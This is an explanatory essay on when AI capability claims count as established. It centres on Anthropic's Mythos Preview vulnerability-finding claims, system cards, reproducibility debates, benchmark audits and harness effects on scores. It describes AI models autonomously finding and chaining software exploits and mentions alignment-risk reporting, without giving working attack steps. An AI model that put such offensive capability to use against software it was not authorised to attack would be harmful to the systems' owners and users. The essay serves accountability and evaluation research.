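# Reproduction Steps, System Cards and Follow-up Reports: When an AI Capability Claim Counts as Established

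## Launch posts, system cards and the claims they make

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something, at some rate, cost or degree of independence. Developers make such claims whenever they announce a new model, often when few outsiders can try it. A claim counts as established when it has enough support for outsiders to accept it without relying on the developer's word. People disagree about how much support that takes. Some consider a claim unproven until outsiders can repeat the work. Others will accept a result that anyone can check, evidence that the developer seals now and opens later, or the judgement of testers with private access to the model. Some also think a serious enough warning deserves action before anyone has proved it.

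On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company could describe very few of them in public because most were still open to attack, and it promised to report within 90 days.

### The documents

A launch post is the developer's public announcement of a model or a result. Executives or research staff write it, and it leads with the most striking results. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), for instance, announced Google's model of that name on 30 September as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence, "rolling out soon". A system card is a longer document, also written by the developer's staff, on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It usually comes out with the launch, though not always on the same day. Google's safety post on Argon, *Developing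 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed the launch by 13 days. A follow-up report comes later still and is supposed to supply evidence or results missing at launch. It is due on the date the developer promised, if there was one.

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They suggested that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model attach a record of its intended use and measured performance, with scores split by race, sex, skin type and other groups. They wrote two samples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they intended model cards to be a page or two long. *Blueprints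 of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the next step, under the name "System-Level Transparency". Meta argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a description of the model alone leaves out much of what can go wrong.

Publication then became a political commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated earlier promises to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no card, a week after a spokesperson had called the documents "forthcoming". Google later published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager", and told Fortune that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model. That August, British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, and accused it of "a troubling breach of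 trust". Fortune reported that the company replied that it was meeting its commitments. Promises of a later report, and disputes over whether it came on time, were therefore familiar before Mythos.

By 2026 system cards had grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* called the card's publication an unusual step, since Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public. The card covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, whether the model behaves as its makers intend, the model's possible welfare, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and odd or amusing outputs. Cybersecurity, the subject that drew attention to the model, takes up seven pages. Anthropic's security researchers describe individual flaws in detail in a separate blog post, and Anthropic's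 *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the risk that the model will act against its operators' wishes.

Google divides the material differently, publishing a 14-page model card for Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. The card fits the "simple, structured overviews" that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index describes. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on misuse and loss of control, with several sections on tests by outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the division but found the long report frustrating. He said it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant, and switched between older Gemini models as the comparison so that Argon always came out ahead.

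Length, then, is a poor guide to whether a reader can trace a claim to its evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that results across the industry are scattered over leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs. A monitoring tool built for that project, covering 5,816 models and 101,843 results, found systematic gaps in what developers report. The documents also change after publication, so anyone citing a card should note the date of the version. One day after the Mythos launch, Anthropic removed from the card a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model. OpenAI added new test results on 3 August to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a web page dated 9 July.

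### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced Mythos Preview and a programme for using it. Anthropic wrote that over a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

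A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the blog post that accompanied the launch, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that zero-days matter to the testing of AI models because a model that "finds" an already published flaw may be remembering it from its training data, which is impossible if nobody has reported the flaw.

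A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-4747, for example, describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running its file-sharing service. Outsiders can look up the flaw in the catalogue, but the entry is not evidence of how much help the finder had.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishing details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic also had professional reviewers check the most severe findings before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers with bad reports. The process was slow, and at launch maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues therefore withheld the rest, and they acknowledged that this made some of their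 claims difficult to verify.

Even the word "thousands" involved some extrapolation. Contractors manually reviewed 198 reports, and their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if those proportions held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. The 89% measures agreement about severity, not the true positive rate, which is the share of reviewed findings that reviewers judged to be real.

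Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse. A model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, and the company wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to a group of partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described a more specific worry, that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploit components and combine those into complete attacks. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction. Outsiders had the claims but could not run the model.

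### Six kinds of claim

"Mythos Preview is extremely good at hacking" combines several claims that need different evidence. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), asks what exactly the developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The brief applies these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA covers three fields in one format. According to the brief, it gives little or no support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning.

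Anthropic's comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" has the same problem. The company mostly tested how well the model found and exploited flaws. For human performance, it could cite penetration testers, people paid to break into systems, who said that some of the exploits would have taken them weeks. A timed trial of people on the same tasks would be much stronger support than these expert estimates.

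The easiest claim to support is that a system did something once, because one confirmed case is enough, no matter how many attempts failed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD has patched the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues explained the mechanism in detail, so a competent outsider can compare the old code with the new and see that the bug was real.

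Readers can interpret a claim about a success rate only if they know the number of trials, the test conditions and how much the successes overlap. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The system card describes the formal version of this test, which had 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes come from those trials, the rate is about 72%. But the test environment left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model could break into Firefox as people use it. Nearly every success also relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic reported this and reran the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did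 better than the older models. In all, it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use one.

Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview beat other models. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted it ahead on 17 of the 18 comparisons Anthropic published, all based on Anthropic's own reported figures. Such comparisons easily go wrong because each model has to be tested on the same tasks with the same harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten trials per puzzle and the older models thirty, and it warned that its numbers might not match earlier ones because it had since caught grading errors. OpenAI similarly warns in its system cards that its scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

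The claim that a model produced a working exploit unaided combines a result claim, about the exploit, with a process claim, about how it came about. Outsiders can test the result claim by running the exploit, but the exploit itself gives little sign of how it was produced. Carlini and colleagues wrote that no human took part in finding or exploiting the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. They described their method: an isolated copy of the software, a prompt of about a paragraph, many copies of the model each assigned to a different file, and a last copy to filter out trivial reports. The description helps, but a full record of the run would settle the matter.

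Two examples show why that record is worth asking for. Anthropic's system card describes claims by its own staff, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. On a closer look, each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in nature, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In a borderline case from the security post, the model worked alone up to a point on several browser exploits, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe.

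The reported cost of a finding depends on what is included in the total. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues added that this number makes sense only "with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. Both figures are valid, but a software company budgeting for such a search would want the larger one, plus the pay of the people who check the reports.

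The hardest claim to support is that no other model can do something. At Argon's launch, Google said the model had found a flaw in hospital software that other frontier AI models had missed, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. To judge this, a reader would need to know which models Google tried, how many times and with what harness. If a strong model needs a thousand runs to make a discovery, a rival's failure in ten runs is almost no evidence that it can't make the same one. Such claims also go out of date. Anthropic worded one more carefully in its system card, writing that no other frontier model had "previously" completed a simulated company network, which stays true even if a later model completes it.

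### The two promises

Anthropic promised on its 7 April launch page that "within 90 days, Anthropic will report publicly on what we've learned", which put the deadline at 6 July. The report was also to cover the vulnerabilities fixed and the improvements made, so far as the company could disclose them. Anthropic did not list specific items, and the limit to what "can be disclosed" let it decide how much to publish. It also planned to work with security organisations on practical recommendations, but gave no date for them.

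The second promise concerned flaws that Anthropic could not yet describe. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash of a hidden document and promised to release the document once the flaw was fixed. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets readers check later that nobody has altered the text. Carlini and colleagues added an outer limit of 90 plus 45 days from the day Anthropic reports a flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on launch day, that limit was 20 August. The count had not begun for flaws still waiting for human review, and Anthropic had thousands of findings to work through.

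Anthropic's promises did not cover every kind of claim. Opening a sealed document can show that a flaw was real and that Anthropic knew of it in April, and a report on fixed vulnerabilities can support a claimed count. But the claims that Mythos Preview had worked alone and cheaply depend on records of the model's runs, which neither promise mentioned.

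## The view that a claim is unproven until outsiders can repeat it

Some of Anthropic's critics thought that sealed documents and a later report were no substitute for reproduction steps, meaning instructions complete enough for an outsider to obtain the same result. For a software flaw, these steps include the program's version, the input that triggers the flaw and the expected effect. For a claim about what a model can do, they would also need to include the model's version, its prompts and harness, and the number of attempts. A claim without such steps may be true, but on this view outsiders should not rely on it yet.

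### What the critics of Mythos asked for

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, took the strictest position. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised companies to postpone any purchase, strategy or risk decision that relied on the Mythos claim until 6 July, when Anthropic's report was due. Ottenheimer had found no reproduction steps in Anthropic's launch post, system card or late-May progress update. Anthropic's researchers had explained the OpenBSD flaw well enough for a specialist to confirm it, but nobody without access to the model could repeat the work that led to its discovery.

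Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the price of its public Opus model, and Ottenheimer objected that customers could not confirm what they were paying for. Ottenheimer's advice, mainly for buyers, was to require any AI security vendor to supply reproduction steps and a list of verified, fixed CVEs, and not to accept the model's own tally of findings. A model can generate thousands of reports of possible flaws, whereas a fixed CVE normally means that a maintainer examined the flaw and thought it real enough to change the code. Ottenheimer also wrote in advance that a July report with verified CVEs and reproduction steps would substantiate the claim, but that one repeating figures graded by the model would not.

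In April, Ottenheimer listed what the system card's cybersecurity pages lacked in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Anthropic gave no false-positive rate, named no outside testers and offered no harness that others could run. It also didn't compare the model with fuzzers, which security teams already use to find flaws by feeding software large numbers of odd inputs. The launch page, the security post and the card all came from Anthropic and mostly cited one another. Ottenheimer's sharpest criticism relied on a result that Anthropic itself disclosed. When the company reran its Firefox test without the two easiest bugs, the model's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

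The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was more sympathetic at first. In April, he and David Lie credited Anthropic with trying to act responsibly in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They most wanted to know the rate of false alarms, which the contractors' agreement with the model about severity did not show. Researchers working with similar models had found that an AI that catches nearly every real bug may also report convincing flaws in already-fixed code. If Mythos Preview did that, its users would still need skilled people to separate real bugs from false alarms.

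By June Schneier had lost patience. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he welcomed the number of flaws the model was finding but called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and just said "trust us". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complained similarly in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic could present the restriction as a public service when it also kept experts from validating the claims. The writer Cal Newport went furthest. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody independent had verified them.

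### The claimant's interest

A developer gains customers and investors when people believe its claims, so its word is weaker evidence than an outsider's, even if nobody lies. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases as advertising, though it grants that this does not make everything in them false. Writing about Mythos on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer pointed out that on 1 June, before its report was due, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Several companies trying out the model, including Google, Nvidia and Cisco, were also investors in Anthropic.

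Scientists have traditionally dealt with unproven claims by having somebody else repeat the work. Robert Boyle insisted on it in the 17th century, when his air-pump experiments were controversial, and in the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that an event nobody can reproduce has no significance for science.

Medicine offers the best data on whether a sponsor's interest affects results. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, against 50% of those with a government sponsor. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since a company may only pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among the most cited trials with industry money, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of those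 funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal studies, found favourable results in fewer of the industry-sponsored studies (47%) than of the others (72%), though it covered so few studies that the difference could be due to chance.

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reports that industry funding biases human studies towards the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound. It suggests that the sponsor influences how researchers frame the question, carry out the study and choose what to report. An outsider who follows a developer's steps exactly can catch a wrong number or a lucky run, but is still using the test the developer chose. Anyone who repeated Anthropic's Firefox test exactly would also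 leave out the browser's process sandbox, and might well get the same high success rate. So repetition removes the claimant's bias only if outsiders choose some of the tests themselves.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran the leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and compared its results with the published scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch's test. The widest gap was 2.8 points, every gap fell within sampling error, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare. (Mistral Large's published score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed.) This counts against Newport's near-total discount. But Epoch used only one benchmark and could test only models it had access to. Developers have good reason to report a test accurately when they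 know others can rerun it, so the finding may not carry over to claims that nobody can rerun.

One accurate score may not show that a model's other scores are reliable, either. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models whose scores Epoch confirmed. Yet *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team "fudged" the Llama 4 results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. The same paper reports that OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers kept the funding quiet until the launch, and OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

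Developers seldom include an outside test in their reports, even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on such models. Only 8 included a third-party evaluation, and 22 copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports.

### Two audits of what outsiders can check

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to measure how much of what developers publish can be checked. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 frontier labs to see whether outsiders could validate them using only the information that came with them. Chaudhury scored each claim on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility and found that 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions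 of the test protocol, and lack of access to the evaluation context.

The Mythos announcement has similar faults. Its comparison with skilled humans is loosely worded, and an outsider would need the model to repeat the Firefox test.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, studied a larger and more varied collection of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in a standard way. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Raters would call 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, leaving about 42% in between. Safety claims did worst, at 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

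The two headline figures measure different things. A claim can be well supported by an outside test that nobody else can repeat, and a claim with a complete protocol can still be wrong. Mahule's sample combines developers' own cards with HELM's reports, so 38.1% is not a score for developers alone.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. If they were a random sample of all such claims, any true share between roughly 13% and 33% would be plausible. The real uncertainty is larger because the claims come from only 16 documents, and claims in the same document probably share the same faults. Mahule got an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data to see how much the result changes. That interval accounts for chance variation in sampling, but a different sort of document could still give a different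 result.

A self-made rubric adds uncertainty that a confidence interval doesn't cover, because the auditor decides how much detail is enough. A more lenient auditor could read the same documents and pass many more claims. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which scored the fact sheets that vendors give to public agencies, describes its rubric as a comparative lens and not a definitive audit. The ICML papers can sensibly be read the same way. Comparisons within one audit are safer than its totals, since a strict rubric is strict with every claim. Mahule's finding that safety claims are the weakest also fits *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a separate study of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% of those cards covered evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs.

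Both audits are evidence that developers often leave out information a checker would need, but we can't tell from either how many of the claims are true.

### When the steps are dangerous

Attackers can use the steps for reproducing an unpatched flaw against anyone who runs the software. Maintainers had patched almost none of the Mythos findings at launch, so Anthropic had a good reason not to publish steps for the unpatched ones.

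The critics mostly accept this. Ottenheimer asked for CVEs that maintainers had already fixed. In cablepull's *Open Letter* (2026), posted three days after the launch, Mehmet Yilmaz wrote that nobody was asking Anthropic to put working attacks in a blog post, and called for independent tests under protocols made public before the scores. Schneier and Lie, on Schneier on Security, wanted aggregate performance figures. A false-alarm rate would not help an attacker, so the danger of misuse can't explain why Anthropic left it out at launch.

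*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply. It describes an "evidential inversion" in which the AI safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Its example is Mythos Preview, where this problem appeared even under the most cooperative disclosure arrangements currently visible. The paper argues that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, should sort such claims by how much evidence their authors can share.

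By default, authors would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If that would create a material risk of misuse, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence, and the authors would publish a summary. When evidence is too sensitive even for a panel, the authors could still mention the claim as context, but could not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release.

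The proposal has an obvious gap, since a developer can avoid a conference's rules by publishing on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but Anthropic hardly needed that legitimacy in April. Within six days of the Mythos launch, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the model, according to Ottenheimer on flyingpenguin.

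### When outsiders cannot run the model

Outsiders can't repeat a result if they can't run the model, however good the instructions are. Mythos Preview was the extreme case, but a public release does not always solve the problem. In June 2026, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent testers had been unable to fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. When a filter flagged a question as risky, the system either refused to answer or passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, one of the testers, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the older model filled in, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic insisted on keeping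 users' prompts for 30 days, which would have included the foundation's private questions.

Outsiders cannot repeat some of the developer's own tests either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that several headline results depended on internal frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did in their cards about model comparisons and contamination (test questions that had leaked into the training data).

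A developer can answer this objection in two ways. It can give a few outsiders access to the model, which raises questions about who they are and what they may publish. Or it can make a smaller claim, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". For example, Anthropic could have claimed only that certain flaws were real, which outsiders can confirm without the model, and presented the rest as its own experience.

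Even with full access, repeating a discovery can be expensive. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw once in a thousand runs. An outsider who tries a hundred runs has about a 10% chance of finding it, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost up to $20 a run, and at that price 3,000 runs could cost nearly $60,000. A failed repetition on a small budget is therefore weak evidence against the claim. It makes more sense to measure how often the model finds similar flaws, because an outsider can do that without finding the same one again.

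### When checkable paperwork replaces substance

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) raise a different worry in *Don't Trust the Process*, that checks can make people trust a developer more than they should. They examined cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify a specific claim about an AI system without full access to it. To build such a method, researchers have to turn a messy governance question into something a computer can calculate. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind this step are often faulty and that a dishonest developer can exploit the loopholes.

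*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a mathematical certificate to an AI agent's important actions, but acknowledges that the certificate proves only that the action met the condition somebody wrote down. For example, a certificate might prove that an agent stayed within its spending limit even though the agent bought the wrong thing.

The argument by Paris and colleagues also applies to Ottenheimer's demand, though they were not writing about reproduction steps. Suppose Anthropic had published fifty fixed CVEs with complete steps. Outsiders could have triggered all fifty flaws in old versions of the software and confirmed that they were real. They still would not have known how many false reports the model had produced, how much people had helped, or whether an older model would have found the same flaws. Anthropic would also have chosen which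 fifty to publish. Anthropic claimed that the model could find bugs, and outsiders would have to repeat the search to check that.

Rules that force developers to publish more can fail in similar ways. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws and proposals that would make developers disclose their training data. It finds that the required disclosures often don't match the stated goal, that enforcement is lacking, and that the information may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

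Checking is still worthwhile, and Paris and colleagues themselves call for more rigorous verification, both technical and non-technical. A person who reruns a test with tasks of their own choosing is much harder to fool than a reader with a checklist, but this only helps if someone actually reruns the test. Chaudhury's 21% is the share of claims that outsiders could verify, and the share that anyone has verified may be much lower.

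### Unproven and false

A claim that nobody can check may still be true. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about compressed models, which are smaller versions of a model that should perform about as well as the original. Five of the claims could not be assessed. In four cases the original researchers had left out something essential, such as the sample size or the baseline, and two of those four were among the most cited results in the field. The paper recorded them as impossible to assess and said that they might well be true.

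Critics of Mythos did not always keep to this standard. In the June post where he complained about "trust us", Schneier also wrote that the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true". A reader named Chris Drake replied that Schneier could not say so yet, because Anthropic had not released the data. Drake's logic was right, because the missing data was not evidence against the claim, though tests with other models might be. Schneier could fairly have said that nobody had shown Mythos to be better.

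Ottenheimer's June summary ended by advising readers to treat an unproven capability as unproven. He went further in another post that month, *The National Academies Launders Mythos* (flyingpenguin, 2026). The US National Academies had published a report on AI and cybersecurity with a chart that put Mythos Preview at 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a short description. The chart cited a 2025 paper, but the figure was Anthropic's own, from 2026. Ottenheimer was right to object, because readers of the chart would not have known that the score came from the developer. But he also called the score "proven false", on the grounds that cheaper models had detected the FreeBSD flaw and Cisco had found that results did not depend on the model. Those findings matter for whether Mythos was unique, but showing that the score was false would have required running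 Mythos Preview on CyberGym and getting a different result.

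## What a repeatable evaluation report contains

To check a published score, an outsider needs to know which version of the model the developer ran, with what prompts and tools, how many times, and how the developer graded the answers. Several groups have tried to list everything a report should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) fits system cards most closely.

### The STREAM standard

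STREAM, a reporting standard published in August 2025, covers benchmarks that measure whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that one of them had written, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version.

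| Group | Criteria | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the danger that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; the origin of the answer key and any checks on it; who or what graded the answers, by what process, and how far graders agreed |
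| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools, harness and resource limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | The number, qualifications, scores and working conditions of human participants, or the reason for having none and the comparison that replaces them |
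| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its effect on the developer's decisions; the results that would have changed it; a forecast of near-term improvement; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. All the information has to appear in one document, so a system card gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

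STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a bad test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see that it is bad. Full marks don't guarantee that an outsider can repeat the result, either, because even a very detailed report may describe a private model version, harness or set of questions, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the standard for benchmarks, and it has no criterion for whether a person helped the model during a long task, which was one of the main questions about Mythos Preview. They expect that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

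### The model version and its settings

The report should name the exact versions tested and state whether any of them is the one customers will use. The sample wording in STREAM identifies an invented model by name, date and time to the second. Developers test several snapshots of a model before release, and a score from an early snapshot, or from one without safeguards, may be higher or lower than the finished product's. On two of its chemical and biological tests, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them.

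Some safeguards are hard for an outsider to notice. Simula found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that lowers their performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Someone who reran one of Anthropic's tests with that safeguard active could get a lower score and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had inflated its original score.

A system card may also cover a different product from the one whose scores appear in the launch post. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. It published capability scores for Pro, including 83.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and 89.3% on BrowseComp, which tests web research, but the system card covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), who pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, could find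 no public safety tests of Pro. They had come across the problem by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The score was surprisingly high, and they had no published figure to compare it with.

They soon had to correct their post. Readers told them that a Pro version is probably the same underlying model as Thinking, with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI had also not published separate system cards for Pro versions since at least o3-pro, in 2025. One reader suggested that OpenAI considers any such setup safe if the model inside it is safe to release.

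That may be a fair reason for doing one safety assessment instead of two, but it doesn't make a Pro score repeatable. An outsider can imitate Pro by querying Thinking many times and having a model choose the best answer, but can't recreate OpenAI's version exactly because OpenAI doesn't release the model's full reasoning. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card that parallel computation could raise scores on some tests, and it ran its biology tests on the Pro version partly for that reason. It may have done the same privately for GPT-5.4 Pro. If Pro is only Thinking with more computation, OpenAI could have said so in the card and included the extra scores.

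### The harness

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. A clear recent example is the results on ARC-AGI-3 of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. This benchmark consists of simple turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its makers calibrated the games so that people can solve all of them, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

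ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

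| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best score from each harness, and they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high. Astra did far better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

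OpenAI had explained the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output.

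OpenAI argues that its settings are the ones its customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any provider's special settings makes comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable, since the higher score matters more to a customer choosing a product and the lower one to a researcher comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

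Problems arose when people quoted the scores without the labels. OpenAI's launch post gave the 99.9% ARC-AGI-3 score without naming a harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement over 7.8%, but a smaller one than the quoted comparison implied.

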